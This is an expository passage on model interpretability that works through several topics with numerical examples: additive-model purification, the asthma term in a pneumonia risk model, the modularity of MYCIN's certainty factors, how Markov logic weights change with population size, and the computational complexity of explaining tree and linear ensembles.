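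Wright and colleagues report that PROSE was straightforward to maintain and that product experts could understand its contents with a little help. This is weak evidence, because they built the system themselves and did not measure it against XCON, but it is consistent with how the two systems were designed. A definite statement about what is allowed keeps its meaning when other statements are added. When a rule specifies what to do next, however, another rule may run instead, so readers can't always tell from the rule's text what will happen.

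### Additive models and the size of a main effect

Additive models avoid competition between rules, because every term always counts towards the total. But once some terms cover two inputs at a time, the size of the other terms becomes ambiguous. Take two yes-or-no inputs, each of which is 1 half the time, independently of the other, and the model

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

The *main effect* of an input is the part of the output that the model assigns to that input alone. The main effect of x₁ appears to be 1 here. However, the same model can also take the form

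F = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25 + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5),

in which it appears to be 1.5. The two forms agree on all four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1.5 + 0 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 3 |

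A third form, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁(1 − x₂), makes it appear to be 2. All three numbers make sense, because turning x₁ on adds 1 to the output if x₂ is off and 2 if x₂ is on, and the average is 1.5. In the flu example, the weight on vaccination changed because adding age gave a different model. Here the model stays the same, so no amount of data could show which form is right.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, settle the matter by convention. They call an interaction *pure* if its average is zero for every fixed value of either input. *Purification* moves everything else into the main effects. For the first form above, it works as follows:

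1. The term x₁x₂ equals 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. When x₁ is on, its average is therefore 0.5. Moving this 0.5 into the main effect of x₁ raises it from 1 to 1.5.
2. In the cases where x₁ is on, the interaction is now −0.5 if x₂ is off and 0.5 if x₂ is on. Where x₁ is off, it is still 0.
3. Averaged over x₁, this gives −0.25 when x₂ is off and 0.25 when x₂ is on. Moving these averages into the term for x₂ raises its main effect by 0.5, also to 1.5.
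4. What is left of the interaction is 0.25 when the inputs agree and −0.25 when they differ, so every average is zero.

The result is the second form of the model. The full convention also centres each main effect on zero, which only changes the constant. When the inputs are correlated, step 3 can bring back the averages that step 1 removed, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the averages settle at zero.

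Everyone who purifies the same model gets the same numbers, provided they average over the same population. If x₂ is on in a share q of cases, still independently of x₁, the purified main effect of x₁ is 1 + q, which is 1.1 when q is 10% and 1.9 when q is 90%. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model and get different main effects because their patients differ.

Even the sign of a main effect can change. The staircase light from earlier has the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and the purified main effect of the bottom switch is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of the time that the top switch is up. With the same wiring, this effect is +0.8 in a house where the top switch is up 10% of the time and −0.8 in a house where it is up 90% of the time. A reader who also looks at the interaction will not be misled, but has to interpret the two components together.

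### The asthma term in the pneumonia model

Reading a single term can still be very useful. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a rule-learning method produced a strange rule, which implied that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

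The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, they might have sent these patients home. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided against using it because they did not know what other patterns like this it had learned.

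Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the same records, with 46 terms for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs. On the ranking score that Letham and colleagues used for their stroke lists, it reached 0.858, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The model had a separate term for asthma that lowered the predicted risk, so anyone who looked at that term could see the problem without working through individual patients. A doctor could then set the term to zero, or raise it, and leave the other 55 unchanged.

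This worked largely because of the form of the model. An input that has its own term and appears in no pair shifts every patient's score by the same amount, and rewriting the pairs cannot change that. If asthma also appeared in a pair with age, the doctor would have to correct both terms, and how the effect was split between them would depend on the convention used.

The term also did not show why asthma seemed to protect patients, so people who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the reason. Setting the term to zero may not remove the whole effect, because other inputs that often go with asthma, such as chronic lung disease, may account for part of it. Deleting asthma from the records and retraining the model could be worse, because the terms for those other inputs could take over some of the protective effect, and there would no longer be a term labelled "asthma" to make it visible.

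## Why uncertain rules cannot be read one at a time

Definite statements like PROSE's constraints keep their meaning when someone adds others, but rules that hold only most of the time usually do not. Designers attach a number to such a rule to show how strongly its evidence supports its conclusion, and the right number often depends on the other evidence available.

### Syntactic and semantic modularity

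Builders of early expert systems often praised rules for being modular, because a programmer could add or delete one without changing the rest. This property is *syntactic modularity*. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986), Heckerman and Horvitz argued that the praise confused it with *semantic modularity*, which a set of rules has if what each rule asserts stays true whatever other rules and evidence are present.

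Logical rules have both. One example is the rule that if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect. Someone could add a rule that contradicts this one, but no further fact about the lines can make it false. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* follows Judea Pearl in splitting the property into two principles. Once we know that the lines are parallel, we can conclude that they do not intersect, however we learned this (*detachment*) and whatever else we know (*locality*). XCON's rules lacked this property because they specified actions instead of stating facts.

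Uncertain rules keep the syntactic property, since a programmer can delete "if the grass is wet, it probably rained" from a program and the program will still run. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that such rules rarely have the semantic property, because new information can always change both an uncertain belief and how much a given piece of evidence should count towards it.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

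Their main example was MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. Each of its rules has a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1, which measures how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. A positive factor raises the belief and a negative one lowers it. If two rules with factors a and b support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as follows:

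```
both positive:    a + b − ab
both negative:    a + b + ab
opposite signs:   (a + b) / (1 − the smaller of |a| and |b|)
```

Heckerman illustrates this with a story about a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour Dr. Watson phones to say that a burglar alarm is ringing at Holmes's house. Watson likes practical jokes, so the rule from his call to the alarm gets a factor of only 0.5. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, also reports the alarm, and her rule gets 0.9. Together they give

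0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Another rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99. MYCIN multiplies the factors along a chain of rules, so the two calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94.

MYCIN's creators, Shortliffe and Buchanan, defined these numbers in terms of probabilities, but their meaning remained unclear for years. Under their definition, a factor of 0.7 closes 70% of the gap between the current probability and 1, and a factor of −0.5 halves the current probability. Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (also from 1986) that the result then depends on the order of the evidence. If the probability starts at 0.4, applying the 0.7 factor first raises it to 0.82, and the −0.5 factor then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability first falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

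Heckerman started instead from the properties that the creators had wanted, such as that order should not matter. He proved that any number with these properties must be a function of the *likelihood ratio*,

λ = P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | hypothesis is false).

One such function reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly. The certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 if λ is smaller. A factor of 0.5 means the evidence is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and a factor of 0.9 means it is ten times as probable. By Bayes' theorem, each ratio multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. The two calls therefore multiply the odds of an alarm by 2 × 10 = 20, which gives a combined certainty factor of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, as before.

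A reader can easily mistake a certainty factor for a probability. If the alarm had a 1% chance of ringing before anyone called, its odds were 1 to 99 and are now 20 to 99. The probability is therefore about 17%, even though the certainty factor is 0.95. Horvitz and Heckerman stress this difference between a change in belief and a level of belief in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a companion to the paper on modularity. They found that the medical systems MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 both relied on the unstated assumption that each change in belief is the same whatever else is known.

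### When certainty factors are correct

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the calls are independent of each other both when the alarm is ringing and when it is not. If Watson told Mrs. Gibbons about the alarm and she then phoned without having heard it, her call adds little evidence, but MYCIN would still count it in full. Heckerman gives a real example from the Chernobyl accident, after which radio, television and newspapers reported thousands of deaths. Someone who hears all three reports should believe them more than someone who hears one, unless they learn that all three came from the same source. The combination formula gives the same result whether or not they have learned this.

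Heckerman and Horvitz found that the conditions can fail even when the evidence looks perfectly independent, so avoiding correlated evidence is not enough. Suppose someone gives you one of three jars, each equally likely. Jar 1 contains one white and one black jelly bean, jar 2 contains two white ones, and jar 3 contains two black ones. You draw a bean, look at it and put it back. How much should a black bean change your belief that you have jar 1?

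| Earlier draw | Chance of jar 1 before the black bean | Chance of jar 1 after it | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| white | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| black | 1/3 | 1/5 | −0.5 |

The rule "if black, then jar 1" would need three different factors, even though in every row the chance of jar 1 is 1/3 before the black bean is drawn. Draws from any one jar are independent. But "not jar 1" means "jar 2 or jar 3", and an earlier draw shows which of these it could be. After a white bean rules out jar 3, a black bean rules out jar 2 and leaves only jar 1.

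The same difficulty arises whenever there are at least three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and more than one piece of evidence about them. Most medical diagnoses fit this description. Heckerman and Horvitz believe that practical systems can rarely meet the conditions for semantic modularity.

The jar example can be written as rules. In a 1987 sequel, *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz do this for two draws with six rules about jar 1, four of which mention both draws. A reader can interpret each of these rules on its own only because it includes the evidence that would otherwise change its meaning. The number of such rules grows quickly as evidence accumulates.

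MYCIN may still have given good advice. Its creators defended certainty factors by showing that it performed as well as experts in the field, though they admitted that many of its rules were not modular in the semantic sense. A system can give good answers if its designers adjust the rules until they work well together. People who read or edit one rule by itself are the most likely to go wrong, because they might take its number to be a fact about infections in general when it is only right alongside the other rules.

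### Explaining away on the lawn

The lawn example has the same problem with only two causes. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone and 0.98 after both. Seeing it wet raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.49.

If the observer then finds out that the sprinkler was on, only two cases remain, wet grass with both causes (probability 0.0588) and wet grass with the sprinkler alone (0.192). The probability of rain is now

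0.0588 / (0.0588 + 0.192) = 0.23.

This fall from 0.49 to 0.23 is called explaining away. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but seeing wet grass makes them dependent. The probability of rain does not fall back to 0.20, because rain still makes wet grass slightly more likely when the sprinkler is on (0.98 instead of 0.8). If the observer instead finds that the sprinkler was off, rain becomes certain, since nothing else in this network can wet the grass.

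Written as a MYCIN rule, "if the grass is wet, then it rained" would need a certainty factor of 0.74 when we don't know whether the sprinkler was on, 0.18 when we know it was on, and 1 when we know it was off.

Even without any news about the sprinkler, the strength of the rule depends on the gardener's habits. Suppose the sprinkler starts to run with a probability of 0.6. The chance of rain with wet grass is then 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.98) = 0.1896, and the chance of wet grass without rain is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384. The probability of rain given wet grass falls to 0.1896 / 0.5736 = 0.33. The weather has not changed, and neither has the effect of rain on grass. Other habits give other answers:

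| Chance that the sprinkler runs | Chance of rain, given wet grass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.23 |

Someone who learned the rule "wet grass means rain, 49%" in one garden would therefore be wrong in the garden next door.

Holmes has the same problem, because an earthquake can also set off his alarm. With the probabilities Heckerman gives for this story, the factor for "if alarm, then burglary" should be 0.99 when Holmes has no news about earthquakes, and 0.79 once he is sure there was one. MYCIN could even get the direction of the change wrong. News of an earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm rang, and if a rule leads from alarm to burglary, MYCIN raises the likelihood of a burglary too. The earthquake should lower it, because it accounts for the alarm.

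Adding another rule, "if earthquake, then burglary", with a factor of −0.7 would not fully repair this. If nobody has phoned about an alarm, news of an earthquake should leave Holmes's belief in a burglary unchanged, but the new rule would lower it. To get every case right, a programmer would need a separate rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz add that Holmes then realises it is 1 April, so the phone call may be a prank. Taking the date into account doubles the number of rules.

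### What keeps its meaning in a Bayesian network

When the gardener changed her habits, only one of the six numbers in the lawn network changed, the sprinkler's probability of 0.3. The entry of 0.9 for wet grass after rain alone stayed correct, and a reader can understand it without knowing how often the sprinkler runs. This is the main reply to the objection, and Heckerman and Horvitz made it themselves. They recommended Bayesian networks, which they called belief networks, for their weaker, *local* modularity. To interpret a table, a reader needs to know only which variables are its parents. If someone adds a variable, an expert has to revise only the tables of variables that gain or lose an incoming arrow. For the April prank, Holmes needs a new arrow from "1 April" to "phone call" and a new table for the phone call, and his other tables stay the same.

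So Premise 1, that each component has a meaning independent of the others, holds for these tables in a limited sense. It does not hold for the posteriors people usually want to know, such as 0.49, because they depend on several tables at once.

The direction of the arrows matters too. A network with arrows from wet grass to rain, and from both of these to the sprinkler, can describe the same probabilities. It has seven numbers, including the 0.49, and five of them change if the sprinkler's probability goes from 0.3 to 0.6. So a Bayesian network does not guarantee stable tables. The original network's tables are stable because its arrows run from causes to effects. In Heckerman's medical example, the probability of a symptom given a disease is a fairly stable property of the disease, while the probability of the disease given the symptom depends on how common the disease is and on which other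 diseases cause the same symptom. Doctors also find the first probability easier to estimate, but MYCIN's rules had to lead from evidence to conclusions, so doctors had to estimate the second.

D'Ambrosio gave another answer in *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (written in the late 1980s, online since 2013). He tried the three-jar example on HUM, a system he had built that combines probabilities with a logical record of assumptions. The designer states the probability of each colour for each jar only once. Drawing one white bean raises the probability of jar 2 from 0.33 to 0.67, and drawing another raises it to 0.8. D'Ambrosio points out that the rules stay correct for any number of draws and any sequence of colours, so in his view the modularity problem does not arise.

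D'Ambrosio is right about his own rules, but they run from the jar to the colour, like the causal tables of a Bayesian network. Heckerman and Horvitz had objected to rules that run from the colour to the jar. D'Ambrosio shows that a designer can avoid the rules they objected to, but a reader who wants to know what a black bean implies about jar 1 still has to take the earlier draws into account.

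HUM's record of assumptions helps with correlated evidence. In a version of the Chernobyl story, one report makes thousands of deaths 70% likely. When a second report arrives, HUM assumes it is independent of the first, records this assumption and raises the probability to 91%. If later evidence shows that both reports have the same source, HUM withdraws the assumption and returns to 70%. A user can therefore see that the 91% depends on the reports being independent, an assumption MYCIN would have left unstated. D'Ambrosio thought such records could also help explain results, but he had not yet begun to explore this.

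### Turning a posterior into an argument

One way to explain a posterior is to list each piece of evidence with how much it counts for or against the conclusion. The usual measure is the *weight of evidence*, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Charles Sanders Peirce proposed it in 1878, and Alan Turing later arrived at it independently. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and a reader can sum the list. According to Heckerman, the GLASGOW DYSPEPSIA expert system for stomach complaints used these weights to explain its reasoning to users.

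This works well for Holmes's two phone calls. Watson's call has a weight of ln 2 = 0.69 in favour of the alarm, and Mrs. Gibbons's has ln 10 = 2.30. The total is ln 20 = 3.00, so the two calls together make the odds of the alarm 20 times as high. Each weight can be read on its own because each call depends only on whether the alarm is ringing.

It works less well once explaining away is involved. Suppose Holmes gets both calls and also hears a report of an earthquake on the radio. Calculating the weights for a burglary from Heckerman's probabilities gives the following:

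| Order of the explanation | Weight of the two calls | Weight of the newscast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| calls, then newscast | 2.77 | −1.00 | 1.77 |
| newscast, then calls | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |

In both orders, the evidence raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to about 0.06%. But a reader would conclude from the upper row that the newscast was important evidence against a burglary, and from the lower row that it made no difference. In the lower row, its effect shows up as a smaller weight for the calls. Both accounts are correct, because each weight describes the effect of a piece of evidence *given the evidence before it*. In the ProbLog program, the shares of the probability of wet grass that went to rain and to the sprinkler likewise depended on which came first.

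An explanation could show both orders, or state that the earthquake accounts for the alarm. But the number of possible orders grows very fast with the amount of evidence. Five pieces of evidence can be ordered in 120 ways, so a system has to choose which orders to present.

### Markov logic and its weights

The arrows of a Bayesian network must not form a loop, which is awkward when influence runs both ways, as when friends influence one another's smoking. Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in 2006, has no arrows. A model is a list of logical formulas, each with a weight. The probability of a *world*, meaning a complete assignment of true and false, is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the sum of the weights of all the formulas that are true in it. A formula with a variable such as x counts once for every individual that makes it true.

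Take an invented model of a party with a single formula, "the party is a success AND guest x dances", which has a weight of 1. With one guest, there are four worlds:

| Success | The guest dances | Sum of weights | e to that sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 2.718 | 0.475 |

The fourth column adds up to 5.718. Dividing by this total, the *normalising constant*, gives the last column. The party is a success with probability 0.175 + 0.475 = 0.65.

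With ten guests, the same formula and weight make the probability of success 0.998. Each guest contributes a factor of 1 + e to the worlds in which the party succeeds and a factor of 2 to the worlds in which it fails, so the odds of success are (3.718 / 2)¹⁰, or about 493 to 1. A reader of the formula would probably not expect such high odds, since nobody has observed any guest dancing and the model contains no statement that larger parties go better.

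The weight of 1 cannot be converted to a probability on its own, because a formula's probability also depends on all the other formulas, which share one normalising constant with it. If "guest x dances" were the only formula and had weight 1, it would be true of any given guest with probability e / (1 + e) = 0.73. In the model with one guest, the formula about success and dancing has the same weight but a probability of 0.475. Suppose the designer adds "guest x dances" with a weight of −2, to represent that most guests are shy. Success does not appear in this formula, but with ten guests, adding it lowers the probability of a successful party from 0.998 to 0.87.

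A weight has a fixed meaning when we compare complete worlds. Suppose two worlds differ only in that a formula with weight 1 is true in one more case in the first world than in the second. The first world is then e times as probable, whatever the other formulas are. Similarly, if we know for every guest whether they danced, each dancer multiplies the odds of success by e. We can read a weight this way only when everything else is known, but people mostly use probabilistic models because much is unknown.

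Bayesian networks avoid the problem by normalising each table separately. The probabilities of wet and dry grass must add up to 1 for every combination of rain and sprinkler, so changing another table cannot affect them.

### Weights and the size of the population

Poole, Buchman and colleagues, in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*, studied how such models behave as the number of individuals grows. For a simple model like the party, they proved that the probability of success either stays constant or approaches 0 or 1. They describe the switch between the two extremes as a *phase transition*. An extended version of the party model shows how sharp it can be. Give "success AND guest x dances" a weight of 1, "success AND guest x does not dance" a weight of −1, and "guest x dances" a weight of either −0.9 or −1.1:

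| Guests | Chance of success, last weight −0.9 | Chance of success, last weight −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two models make nearly the same prediction for one guest but opposite predictions for a hundred, because each additional guest multiplies the odds of success by about 1.05 in one model and 0.95 in the other. A designer who fitted the weights to small parties could easily end up with either model.

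These extremes are often implausible. Poole and colleagues used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, to plot the share of users aged between 25 and 45 against the number of films they had rated. We would not expect this share to go to 0 or 1 for people who have rated very many films. A Markov logic model that simply linked age to each rating would have to predict one of these extremes, unless age made no difference.

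In an earlier paper, *Aggregation and Population Growth*, Poole and colleagues show that data from one population size cannot determine how a rule applies at other sizes. Suppose people with ten friends are happy if at least five are kind to them. This fits three hypotheses: that a person needs at least five kind friends, that at least half must be kind, or that at most five may be unkind. For someone with 20 friends, these require 5, 10 and 15 kind friends respectively. In ordinary logistic regression, the choice between them depends on which numbers the programmer uses for "unkind" (0 or −1) and "kind" (1 or 0), which few readers would think to check.

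One remedy is to let the weights depend on the population. In *Adaptive Markov Logic Networks*, Jain, Barthels and Beetz argued that a fixed set of weights may not carry over from one set of objects to another, and designed a version of Markov logic whose weights can vary with the number of objects. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks*, also start from the observation that learned weights generalise poorly to populations of a different size. With such methods, a reader needs to know both the population and how a formula's weight depends on it.

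Recent mathematical results suggest that there may be no simple general fix. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, analysed a model of networks with coloured nodes. Large networks behave in one of three ways, and arbitrarily small changes to the weights can switch between them even when the formulas stay the same. Dividing the weights by the number of nodes makes the model predictable, because it always leads to the same one of the three behaviours. But in the limit the weights no longer matter, so for large networks they don't express what the designer meant them to.

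Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, notes that in some models, weights learned on one population lose their meaning on sufficiently large ones. But she proves that if a model has only one property, such as having the flu, and its formulas contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there is"), its behaviour settles down as the population grows, in a way that the weights determine. More positive results of this kind also exist for models with arrows. However, Markov logic can express that each person's risk of flu depends on how many others have it, and she shows that a standard type of model with arrows cannot express this when flu is its only variable.

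Some models avoid any dependence on population size. *Inference, Learning, and Population Size* (Jaeger and Schulte, 2018) connects this to *projectivity*, a statistical property that makes predictions about a group robust to changes in the size of the surrounding population. The paper identifies forms of several modelling languages that guarantee projectivity, but describes the conditions as restrictive. The original party model lacks this property, since inviting nine more guests raises the chance that the first guest dances from 0.65 to 0.73.

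## The computing cost of explaining a combination

Someone who cannot combine the components of a model by hand could have a computer do it and answer questions about the result, such as which facts about an applicant settled the bank's decision. Premise 2, that it is possible to work out what the components imply in combination, would then hold with a machine's help. A computer can answer such questions almost at once for some kinds of model, but for others every known method can take far longer than anyone could wait, even if each component fits on one line.

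### Five questions about one decision

Suppose a bank lets three rules vote on each application. One votes for the loan if the applicant has a high income, another if she has a steady job, and another if she has never defaulted. The bank grants the loan if at least two rules vote for it. An applicant with all three points in her favour gets the loan and asks why. Researchers have mostly studied five kinds of answer:

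| Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Do certain facts suffice for the decision, whatever else is true? | Income and job together do, income alone does not |
| What is the smallest set of facts that suffices? | Any two of the three |
| What is the smallest change that would flip the decision? | Two changes, such as losing the job and defaulting |
| If only some facts are fixed, in what share of cases does the decision stay the same? | With only income fixed, in 3 of 4 cases |
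| How much did each fact contribute? | One sixth each |

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example of facts that are enough to determine a decision. A journal rejects any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else the paper contains.

The contributions in the last row are *Shapley values*, which the SHAP method estimates. To find them, a computer reveals the facts one at a time and treats the hidden ones as coin flips. When all the facts are hidden, the chance of a loan is 50%. A high income raises it to 75% if revealed first and from 75% to 100% if revealed second. If revealed third, it adds nothing, because the other two facts already guarantee the loan. Its average contribution over all orders is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or one sixth.

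Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight possible applicants, so anyone can check these answers by hand. With 100 facts, even a computer can't check every case, and whether it can find a shortcut depends on the form of the model.

### Complexity classes

Computer scientists sort problems by how quickly the computing time grows with the size of the input. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. If n is the input's size, a method that takes n² steps takes four times as long when the input doubles, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long when the input grows by a single item.

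*NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer has a proof that is quick to check. "Can at most five changes flip this decision?" is in *NP* because anyone given the changes can make them and run the model again. *coNP* contains the problems for which a no answer has such a proof. "Do these facts suffice to determine the decision?" is in *coNP* because one applicant who shares the facts but gets a different decision shows that they do not.

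Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder. The question is whether there is a set of at most five facts that keeps the decision the same for every way of filling in the rest. Even checking a proposed set is a coNP problem. Questions of this form make up the class *Σ₂ᴾ* (read "Sigma-2-P"). The class *#P* (read "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many of the possible applicants would get the loan.

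A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems, that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than these, and that counting is harder still. Nobody has proved this, but all the results below rely on it as an assumption.

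### Computational interpretability

Barceló and colleagues use these classes to compare kinds of model. They define one kind as strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is in some complexity class for the first kind and is hard for a strictly larger class for the second. Later work calls this *computational interpretability*. It depends only on the time a computer needs to produce an explanation and involves no people.

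Decision trees do well by this measure because a computer can visit every leaf. To test whether some facts suffice for a prediction, it checks whether all the leaves compatible with those facts have the same prediction. To find the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, it counts how many facts would have to be different to reach each leaf with the opposite prediction, and takes the smallest count.

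Explanations are also quicker to compute for linear scores. To check whether some facts are enough to guarantee the decision, a computer gives every other input its least favourable value and calculates the score once. To find the smallest change that would reverse the decision, it flips inputs one at a time, starting with the one that moves the score most towards the other decision.

Barceló and colleagues proved that the corresponding questions are hard for neural networks, which agrees with the common opinion that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Under a further assumption, they also showed that restricted networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than those with 36.

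But two tasks are hard even for simple models. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for a single decision tree, and counting cases is #P-complete for a single linear score. Each task is easy for the other kind of model, so neither kind is more interpretable on every question.

A computer can count the combinations quickly if the weights are small whole numbers. One hundred items worth up to five points each can only produce totals from 0 to 500. The computer can add the items one by one and record how many combinations reach each total, so it needs a table with 501 entries instead of a list of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Most scores that people work out on paper use small whole-number weights. For large weights, a computer can still approximate the count quickly and well.

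### Single models and ensembles

An *ensemble* takes a vote among several smaller models, as the bank does with its three rules. Random forests and boosted trees are the best-known examples. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared ensembles with their members on the same five questions. Since the members are models that most people would call interpretable, this is close to a direct test of whether a computer can combine readable parts:

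| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts suffice? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Share of cases | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
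| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Combining trees makes every question harder. Combining linear models makes the first three harder, but the last two are already hard for a single linear model. If the weights are small whole numbers, those two become easy for a single linear model but not for a large ensemble. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) has since applied the same approach to additive models.

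### Two linear models and the subset-sum problem

An ensemble of two linear models is enough to make the first two questions hard. The proof relies on the NP-complete *subset-sum problem*, the task of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a given list add up to a target.

Take the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12. Let each number be the points for one yes-or-no fact about an applicant. One linear model votes yes if the total is below 12, and the other votes yes if it is above 12. As Bassan and colleagues define the vote, a tie counts as yes:

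| Total | "Below 12" | "Above 12" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 12 | yes | no | yes |
| exactly 12 | no | no | no |
| more than 12 | no | yes | yes |

The ensemble refuses an applicant only if her points add up to exactly 12. Checking whether it accepts every applicant means checking sufficiency with no facts fixed. It doesn't accept everyone, because 3 + 9 = 12. If it refused only a total of 10, it would accept everyone, because the possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. A fast method for checking sufficiency would therefore also solve the subset-sum problem.

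Finding the smallest change is hard for much the same reason. An applicant with no points gets a yes, and to find the fewest facts we could change to turn that into a no, we have to find the fewest numbers that add up to the target. Bassan and colleagues needed five linear models to prove that the smallest sufficient set problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

A computer that tries a billion subsets a second takes about 13 days to try every subset of 50 numbers and about 36 years to try every subset of 60. Better algorithms are much faster, but all known ones still take exponential time in the worst case.

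However, the proof needs numbers with many digits. If every fact is worth at most five points in each of two models, 100 facts allow at most 501 × 501 = 251,001 pairs of totals, and a computer can go through them as it does for a single score. So the result applies to weights with many decimal places, which training normally produces, but not to the ordinary point scores a doctor might combine.

### Many small trees and a few large ones

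Making the members smaller does not help. Suppose a formula joins 50 short conditions by OR, such as

(A AND B AND NOT C) OR (C AND D AND E) OR …

Each of the 50 conditions can be represented by its own tree with three questions and four leaves. Adding 49 trees that always vote yes brings the total to 99. At least 50 trees vote yes if any condition holds, and only 49 do if none holds, so the majority always agrees with the formula. Checking whether everyone gets a yes is therefore the same as checking whether the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete even with only three facts per condition.

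Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the aggregation and would remain even if the members were drastically smaller. But it starts only when the members contain interactions between inputs. A vote among trees with one question each, like the bank's three rules, is a linear score, so a computer can easily check sufficiency and find the smallest change. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is already hard when each member uses two facts.

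Reducing the *number* of trees does help. A computer can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is easy. The same 300 leaves spread over 75 trees, with four leaves each, have 4⁷⁵ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions take polynomial time, but the number of trees appears in the exponent of the running time, and Bassan and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable.

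Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is still hard for a combination, since it is hard for a single tree. A faster method is to start with all the facts and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still suffice. The resulting set contains no superfluous facts, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Someone reading the trees one by one would probably prefer shallow trees, but combining many of them can make the ensemble harder to explain.

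### Neural networks and long formulas

An ensemble of neural networks is no harder to explain than a single network. Placing the networks side by side and adding an output layer that weights their votes gives one network about as large as all the members together, so any question about the ensemble becomes a question about one network. This is little advantage, because a single network is already as hard to explain as an ensemble of trees.

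Long logical formulas are no better. The proof with 50 conditions started from a formula in which each condition is easy to read, but checking whether the whole formula is always true was the hard part. By this measure, being symbolic does not make a model more interpretable than a neural network. Trees are easy because every case ends at exactly one leaf, so a computer can handle each leaf separately and add the results. The conditions in a formula can overlap, which is also why ProbLog cannot simply add the probabilities of different proofs.

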